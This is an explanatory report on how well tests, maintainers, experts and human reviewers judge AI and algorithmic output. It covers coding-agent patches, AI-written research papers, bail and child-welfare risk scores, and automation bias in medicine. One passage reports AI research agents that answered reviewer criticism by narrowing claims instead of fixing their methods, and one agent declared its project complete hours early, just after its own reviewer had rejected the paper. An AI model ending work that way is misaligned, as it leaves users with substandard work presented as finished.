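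The agent's function passed all 26 tests, which covered cases such as empty text, negative positions and emoji with different skin tones. METR considered its behaviour identical to the human version's. METR's reviewer still found inadequate tests and documentation, formatting problems and poor code quality.

The project already had a function for counting visible characters, but the agent wrote its own code for this. It also added redundant checks on the type of each input and wrote code to handle text with zero characters. That code will never run, because the agent calculated the number of characters as the number of breaks between them plus one, which can never be zero.

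A user wouldn't notice any of this, but a maintainer who later had to correct how the library counts characters would need to change the same logic in two places. METR estimated that the patch needed 15 minutes of repairs.

In another stdlib task, the agent had to write a function that performs an operation on every item in a list. Its version skipped empty positions and returned the list, while the human version did neither. The instructions didn't specify which behaviour was right, the tests didn't check it, and METR's reviewer wasn't sure. Someone who knows how the rest of the library behaves has to make that choice.

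Developers can turn some of these objections into tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a patch works and, separately, whether it meets requirements that maintainers raised during code review, such as compatibility with existing code. Many patches that passed the functional tests violated these requirements.

### Single attempts and newer models

METR doesn't claim that AI agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. Its agents had one attempt at each task, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. A developer might fix the missing documentation by telling the agent to write some. The maintainers' scores can be fairly compared with SWE-bench Verified scores, since both measure a single submission, but they give little indication of how good the code would be after a few rounds of feedback.

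The models are also old by the field's standards. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, a METR researcher on the study, wrote that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold gap can close quickly.

FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition launched in June 2026, provides some newer evidence. Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in the results. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the benchmark has 150 tasks, and more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the criteria for judging solutions. They marked some criteria as "blockers", meaning that they would not merge a patch that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero.

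In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* reported scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Both models had scored above 53% on the previous version, which had smaller tasks and less demanding criteria. The share of mergeable solutions, meaning those that clear every blocker, must be at least as high as the score, because these solutions can still lose marks on other criteria.

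FrontierCode shows that strong models still fall well short of what maintainers ask for on hard tasks. It doesn't repeat METR's comparison, which would require both test results and maintainers' verdicts on the same patches from the newer models. The scores may not have been checked by anyone outside Cognition. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* republishes the results for the earlier version but takes them from Cognition's own leaderboard.

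Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database software Apache DataFusion, gives a more informal account in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026). He wrote in December 2026 that he still saw a lot of AI-generated code that was "correct" but solved the wrong problem. Some of it solved a problem nobody had, or treated a symptom without fixing the cause. A test written for the wrong problem can't reveal these contextual errors. Lamb gives no count, so his account can't show whether they have become rarer.

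### When a rejection does not mean an error

METR asked its maintainers to judge only the patches, but in everyday work they also reject pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, examined 353 rejected pull requests from AI agents by hand. They found clear signs of technical failure in 35.7%, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for procedural reasons, such as duplicating other work or going inactive. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation, so technical failure could account for anywhere between 36% and 69% of the rejections.

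Even the higher figure may leave out some contextual errors, because a working patch can solve the wrong problem without failing a test. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) read the discussions of 30 pull requests that maintainers had not merged and identified the main reason for each. Ten were not merged mainly because of disagreement over design, seven because the solution was incomplete, and only two because of incorrect code or failed automatic checks. The researchers chose part of this small sample deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

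When a maintainer rejects an agent's code over its design, the maintainer may have seen a problem the agent missed, or the disagreement may be one that two reasonable developers could have. The rejection alone is not enough to tell which.

Some maintainers reject work because they think an AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Most maintainers gave no reason. Those who did cited anything from build failures to a feeling that the patch "looks AI to me". Maintainers who act on that feeling are guessing who wrote the patch, which may be sensible when most such submissions are bad, but they will also reject good patches. METR reduced this problem by not naming the source of each patch.

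Maintainers also have less time for each patch when agents produce so many. DataFusion had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb used to feel that every contributor deserved a careful review, because submitting a patch had taken real effort. He stopped giving everyone one when the number of patches became unmanageable, and the project changed its process to bring the effort of reviewing closer to the effort of submitting.

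### When an acceptance does not mean the code works

Acceptance rates are just as hard to interpret. Nachuma and Zibran found that developers had merged 71.5% of 33,596 pull requests from AI agents, which looks far better than the results of METR's study. But the developer who approves an agent's patch is often the one who asked for it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou analysed 25,264 agent pull requests from the summer of 2025. In 78.9% of them, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any fixes and merged it.

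That developer may know exactly what the project needs, but there is no second person to notice what the first one overlooked. The merge rate was almost the same with one person involved (81.2%) as with several (80.3%). However, the two groups handled different kinds of work, and Raida and Hou's data don't show how often the merged code later caused trouble.

Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests and found no sign in 79.1% of them that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. In another 15.4%, a reviewer had either given feedback that the agent acted on or corrected the patch directly. These corrections often concerned missing tests and project conventions, much as in METR's studies. The corrected pull requests still count toward the agent's merge rate, although a person helped finish them.

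*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) provides direct evidence that maintainers accept code that doesn't do its job. The study measured the effect of 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made the software slower at its main task. Tests accompanied 28 of the patches, but in 17 cases they also passed on the old code, so they could show that the software still worked but not that the patch had made it faster.

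Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard for judging automated tests. The reviewers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted, and either decision could have been wrong. A stronger study would plant known errors in some patches and track the others after they were merged. Researchers could then calculate how often maintainers reject flawed patches and how often they reject sound ones, which they can't learn from merge rates or comparisons with old decisions.

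### Research papers that experts rejected

Automated tests cover even less of the work in scientific research. A program can check whether an experiment ran, but deciding whether it answers an interesting question takes judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations", in which they gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results.

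Papers are usually judged by anonymous reviewers, whose decisions vary a great deal. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees assess the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

Those two figures are compatible because the conference rejects most papers. If each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and 125 papers are on both lists, each committee rejects half of the papers the other accepts. But they disagree on only 250 papers, a quarter of the total, because they both reject 625.

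Authors who have spent months on a question can judge an answer in more depth than a stranger with a few hours. One of the two questions was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data fed to an AI model for tables. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

The agents used Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate computing credits for experiments. They reviewed the literature, fixed technical faults, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The researchers repaired a bug in the agents' software, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering for the experiments.

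The experts rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on changing data 1 out of 6. They found some minor results interesting, and the agents' initial ideas resembled the experts' own. But the agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the paper on changing data, the agent tried a few ways of using the model's internal workings to detect a change. When these methods failed, it concluded that no such method could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

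The reviewers were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The sample was also very small, at two papers.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers' preferences, though. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference could have rejected them without review. The researchers also repeated the experiment on changing data with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. The new agent found a real dataset, but it again ran experiments that were too small and failed to make an original contribution.

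AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts. During the project, the agents sent their drafts to outside AI reviewing tools and to a separate copy of the model that saw only the paper and a review form. That copy never recommended acceptance. It pointed out, as the human expert later did, that the agent had hand-picked the traits it studied in the personas paper. In the other paper, it objected that the failure of six hand-designed measures didn't prove that nothing would work.

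Both agents received the criticism in time to act on it, but they added caveats and narrowed their claims rather than starting again with a better approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

The trouble arose partly because the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight. The experts made clear which flaws were fatal. The agents also trusted the most lenient outside tool too much, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

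This experiment can't show how well the AI reviewers tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. To measure how often the AI reviewers reject good papers, the researchers would also have to give them some.

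## What people know about a case that the algorithm does not

The maintainers who rejected working patches sometimes knew things that no test checked, such as that the project already had a function for the job. Experts may also know things about a case that an algorithm doesn't when it predicts whether a patient has a collapsed lung or a defendant will miss a court date. Overriding the algorithm can improve on its prediction when the expert has such knowledge, but probably makes the prediction worse when she doesn't.

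A person can add to an algorithm's prediction in two ways. She may have private information, meaning facts that the algorithm never receives, as when a doctor examines a patient but the algorithm is given only the electronic record. Or she may have the same data as the algorithm but notice a distinction that it has not learned to make.

### A test for human expertise

An expert may be less accurate than an algorithm overall and still know something useful about certain cases, which average accuracy can't show. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) starts from a thought experiment. If two patients have identical X-rays and a doctor can reliably tell which is ill, she must know something that the X-ray doesn't show. Real X-rays are never identical, so the paper's test uses groups of cases that the available algorithms can't tell apart.

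Let X be the data the algorithms receive, Y the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not) and F the set of algorithms. A group of cases S is indistinguishable if, for every algorithm f in F,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

where α is a small number. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, so within such a group no algorithm's predictions say much about who is ill. The algorithms may still know that the group as a whole is at high risk. The test asks whether the expert's judgement covaries with the outcome inside the group. If it does, she is contributing something that the algorithms in F are not.

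Suppose an algorithm estimates a 60% chance of illness for each of 100 patients, and 60 of them are ill. A doctor examines all 100 and says that 50 are ill. She is right about 40 of those, and 20 of the other 50 are also ill. If her opinion added no information, each group of 50 would contain about 30 ill patients. The covariance between her opinion and the outcome is 0.40 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.10.

The hospital can now predict an 80% chance of illness for the first half and 40% for the second, which reduces the average squared error of its predictions from 0.24 to 0.20. Alur and colleagues prove that the reduction is at least four times the squared covariance, minus an allowance of 2α. Here that minimum is 4 × 0.10² = 0.04, which equals the actual reduction.

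Even so, the hospital might be wrong to give her the final say. If it follows the algorithm alone and treats everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, it treats all 100 patients, 40 of them needlessly. If it follows the doctor, it treats 10 people needlessly and leaves 20 ill patients untreated. She makes 30 errors instead of 40, but if missing an illness is more than one and a half times as bad as a needless treatment, her overrides do net harm. Her opinion could still help the hospital decide whom to treat first or test again.

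### X-rays that eight algorithms scored alike

Alur and colleagues tested how well eight algorithms from a public competition detected atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung, in 500 chest X-rays. Three radiologists read the same images, and the majority vote of five other radiologists served as the correct answer. Overall, the three radiologists performed about as well as the algorithms.

All eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 patients. The radiologists' published success rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not.

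| Reader | Healthy patients correctly cleared (of 42) | Ill patients wrongly cleared (of 106) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 41 |

Each radiologist cleared a larger share of the healthy patients than of the ill ones, so their opinions were informative. But letting them overrule the algorithms would have left the number of errors almost unchanged or increased it, and some patients with a collapsed lung would have gone home. It would be better to send these 148 patients for a second look, since the hospital can identify them before anyone knows the diagnosis.

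The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had no private information here and might add more in a clinic. But the correct answers came from their colleagues, so part of their advantage could be a shared way of reading images. The result also applies only to these eight algorithms, from a study published in 2021. A newer model might distinguish between patients whom the older ones could not.

People can still add information when their judgments are tested against a larger set of algorithms. In another experiment, people looked at photographs of groups that had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for an algorithm that used 33 features of each photograph. But people's guesses predicted the outcome even among groups that looked alike to every simple decision tree built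 on those features. Alur and colleagues report a similar result for emergency-room triage, using an earlier version of the test, in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023).

### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Some of the best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again and whether the county would remove the child from home. It used county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, but not what the caller said.

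For more than a year, a software fault made some of these records appear as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones. Their data covered 11,802 reports on which workers had a choice.

The workers were less likely to follow a wrong score. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Investigators accepted for services more than half of the families they visited whose displayed score was too low, but only 15% of the other families they visited in the same score range.

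Workers had more trouble catching scores that were too high. The tool labelled the reports it scored highest "mandatory", and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers were somewhat less likely to follow this label when it was a mistake, but they still investigated 57% of those reports, compared with 66% of all reports with the label. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers noticed when the tool had overestimated the risk.

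The study is weaker evidence that workers had private information than it may appear. They could still open the county's records, so some of what they knew was family history that the tool should have used but had failed to load. The study also compared their decisions mainly with the corrected score, which is only a prediction. It does show the value of giving reviewers the original data as well as the algorithm's output.

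De-Arteaga and colleagues note that these workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and ask whether later recruits would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions without the tool. The less experienced workers may have been right to do so, but a fault like this one would also be more likely to mislead them.

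### Overrides and racial disparities

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened in the same county if the tool had made every decision alone. They assumed it would investigate every report with a score of 15 or more. Between August 2016 and May 2018, it would have investigated 71% of the Black children in the data and 51% of the white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the scores, investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

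The county then supplied updated data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the main results held. A blog post by one of the researchers, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (GroupLens, 2022), gives the revised gaps as 18 points for the tool and 7 for the workers.

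A smaller gap doesn't prove that the workers knew more than the tool, because random overrides would also shrink it. The counts in the original study imply that workers departed from about 36% of the tool's hypothetical decisions. Reversing the same share at random would have cut the 20-point gap to less than 6 points.

Cheng and colleagues got better evidence of what workers knew by observing and interviewing nine caseworkers and four supervisors in July 2021. One caseworker was reviewing a report that the tool had given the maximum score of 20, about a family with a long history of using public services. The child was already in custody, so an investigation would have served no purpose. Another caseworker wanted to investigate a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine, although the tool rated the case as low risk. An earlier report had contained a similar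 allegation.

Workers also thought the tool scored families who relied on public services too high, because the county holds more records on them. Black families tend to have more of these records than white families. Workers who corrected for this could reduce the racial gap without thinking about race, and several workers said the reduction was unintentional.

However, the workers were less accurate than the tool by the study's measure, with 46.5% of decisions correct compared with 51.0%. The measure counts an investigation as correct only if the county removed the child from home within two years or received another report within two months, so an investigation that solved a family's problems would count as a mistake. The workers said they were looking for immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a child left alone, and many of them did not consider the outcomes the tool predicts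 to be signs of abuse. Neither the smaller racial gap nor the lower accuracy shows whether the workers' overrides protected children better.

In some settings, an algorithm can help correct workers' judgments. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to the algorithm's scores reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The study suggests that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

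### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

Bail is a useful comparison because the aim of the decision is much clearer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges had to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested again before the case ended. They overrode 12% of an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them.

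A judge may override the algorithm out of leniency rather than a different view of the risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead.

Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so judges saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score to work out how the algorithm would have performed alone.

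They estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random, although the standard error of that figure is 14 points. The journal version (2025) reports the same main result.

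These estimates depend on the extended trend lines, but other ways of drawing them gave similar results. With one method that relied less on extrapolation, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges also did not seem to be pursuing some other sensible goal, since the result was similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

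The comparison algorithm was a simple points system. When the researchers replaced it with a more sophisticated machine-learning model that predicted better from the same records, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

### What set the better judges apart

About 10% of the judges beat the algorithm. Their success doesn't seem to be luck, because judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for statistical noise. The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues compared a group likely to contain them with the rest.

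Both groups had similar experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants with similar records. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, and no other background characteristic clearly mattered.

The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they used information the algorithm did not have. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions, using only the data the algorithm had. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever else they considered was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, which suggests they would have improved by applying their own usual rules consistently.

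The better and weaker judges saw the same kind of report, which included details that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct especially well. They gave too little weight to warnings from court staff that did predict misconduct, such as a warning that a defendant was a threat to others. In a survey, they rated demographic factors such as race as more important than the better judges did. The better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources.

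The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no such change.

Judges also respond to pressure. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may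 expect more blame if the release goes wrong. Judges may therefore rarely override the algorithm because they are protecting themselves, even when they know something useful about a defendant.

### Human-AI combinations on average

The bail results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

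Pairing a person with an AI system can count as a loss even when the AI makes the person more accurate. If a person is right 70% of the time, an AI system 85% and the two together 80%, the person has gained 10 points, but the AI alone would have done better. An organisation that is legally required to keep a person in charge may care more about the gain, while one deciding whether to add a reviewer to a working system should care about the loss.

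Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task and to reduce it when the AI was better. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, combining the two may reduce performance more often. The experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure how large the loss is with 2026 systems.

The more accurate an AI system is, the harder it is to override correctly. Suppose a system is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a reviewer is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 260 cases, and the reviewer will be right in only 80 of those. If she overrides the system every time they disagree, accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. But if she overrides it only in 50 cases where she knows something specific, and is right in 40 of them, accuracy rises to 93%.

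### When an override is likely to carry information

When both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an override has to be right more than half the time to help. A reviewer's disagreement with the algorithm is poor evidence that the override will be right, particularly if the algorithm is usually better at the task. The reviewer should be able to name a fact that matters to the outcome and that the algorithm lacks or has wrong. The caseworker who knew that the child was already in custody had such a fact. A judge who detains someone for lacking a telephone number also has information the algorithm doesn't use, but it is weak evidence of risk.

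An override also deserves more weight if the algorithm predicts something other than what the decision is meant to achieve. For example, if the algorithm predicts whether the county will remove a child from home, a call worker may be right to have a report investigated because the child is in danger tonight, even if the county will never remove that child. But this mismatch can also excuse poor judgement, because the agency can't check the worker's decisions simply by comparing them with the outcome the algorithm predicts. The agency then needs another measure, such as whether investigators found the danger that the worker described.

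Job titles and years of experience are a weak guide to whose overrides to trust, at least among the bail judges. An organisation could instead ask reviewers to record their reason for each override, and later compare outcomes by reason and by reviewer. This would require many cases per reviewer and a way to estimate what would have happened under the algorithm's recommendation. Where either decision seems defensible, the organisation could decide at random whether the override takes effect, then compare the results.

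## Why reviewers miss errors they are able to see

The call workers in Allegheny County caught many wrong risk scores because they kept looking at the reports themselves. Reviewers often stop doing this once they trust a system, and then miss errors they have the skill to recognise. They may defer to a particular answer, or they may no longer expect errors because errors have become so rare.

### Two forms of automation bias

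In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on people who work with automated aids. Automation bias leads these people to make errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, where they fail to act on a problem because the system raised no alert. For example, a pharmacist might dispense a wrong dose that the software suggested, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared.

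Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured errors of omission in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight and gave some of them a computer aid that announced events needing a response. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid, even though both groups could see the same accurate gauges. Professional pilots make such mistakes too. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, cites error rates of around 55% in flight-simulator studies where pilots had the information they needed to catch the fault.

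Parasuraman and Manzey trace much of the problem to attention. They found that operators become complacent about an automated task mainly when they have manual work to do at the same time, and that practice alone doesn't prevent this. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. Teams are affected too, so adding a second reviewer may help less than expected if both reviewers rely on the same alerts.

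That conclusion is from 2010. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the bias varies in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists on errors of commission. Each radiologist assigned 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide the next step in a patient's care. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

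| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the study's publisher, says the very experienced radiologists had practised for more than 15 years on average. They still gave the right category for only five or six of the 12 images with wrong suggestions, while the inexperienced group got two or three right.

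The table overstates the harm from wrong advice. Correct suggestions probably raised accuracy while wrong ones lowered it, and the experiment can't separate the two effects because nobody read the images without a suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated those scans as unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% when they could see the AI's false findings. The figure fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study may have missed a small effect on the very experienced readers.

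Both experiments exposed people to far more wrong advice than a good system would give. In ordinary use, the benefit of correct advice can outweigh the harm from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screenings, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI support.

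### Doctors who consulted a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

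Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some doctors never saw the errors.

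This trial, too, compares bad advice with good advice and has no group without advice. It shows that 20 hours of training didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion, but it can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

Doctors can also trust a model too little. Sánchez describes an earlier randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. A remedy that only makes reviewers more suspicious would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more correct ones.

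Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't, and found almost no difference. The doctors do not seem to have been copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison can't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake, because the researchers didn't plant any.

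### The arithmetic of rare errors

Reviewers of a good system encounter far fewer errors than reviewers in the experiments above did, so a larger share of their flags will be false alarms even if their skill stays the same.

Suppose 2% of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5% catches 14 errors, misses six and raises 49 false alarms, so 22% of her flags are correct.

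At an error rate of 0.2%, it takes 10,000 outputs to produce 20 errors. She again catches 14 but raises 499 false alarms, and about 3% of her flags are right. If p is the error rate, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

To get that share back to 22% with the same hit rate, she would have to cut her false alarms to about 0.5% of correct outputs, a tenth of her former rate. She also reads about 714 outputs for every error she catches, up from 71. Nearly every time she flags an output, somebody tells her it was fine.

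When errors are rare, a reviewer will probably flag fewer outputs, and in one sense she would be right to. If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, she should flag an output only when the chance that it is wrong exceeds 50%. At an error rate of 2%, that requires a warning sign more than 49 times as common in wrong outputs as in correct ones, and at 0.2%, more than 499 times as common.

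In medicine or aviation, a miss can be far worse than a false alarm. If one output in 500 is wrong and a miss does 499 times as much harm as a false alarm, a reviewer should flag any output with a warning sign that is even slightly more common in wrong outputs than in correct ones. But people become more reluctant to flag as errors become rarer, whether or not the relative harms justify that reluctance.

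### What people miss when errors are rare

People searching images can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

In later experiments, published in 2007 as *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues found that the volunteers could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but were less willing to report a target. As a result, they missed more targets and made fewer false alarms. Several attempts to change this failed.

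Experts are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the images showed cancer, they missed 12%. Some of the improvement may have come from knowing they were in a study, since people often concentrate harder when observed.

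A more accurate system can therefore make its reviewer worse at catching errors and still let fewer errors through. Suppose the system's error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, and the share of errors the reviewer catches drops from 70% to 50%. In 10,000 outputs, she used to miss 60 of 200 errors and now misses 10 of 20. Even if she caught none, only 20 would get through.

If the organisation still relies on the old hit rate, it will expect six errors to get through when ten do, and it might drop another safeguard as a result. The remaining errors may also be more serious or better hidden, because developers tend to fix the obvious faults first. It is unclear how far the figures from visual search apply to people reviewing contracts or code, but those reviewers get the same poor feedback.

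### Loss of skill

Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer used. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

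In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with colonoscopies from the three months before. The share in which doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1.6 to 10.5).

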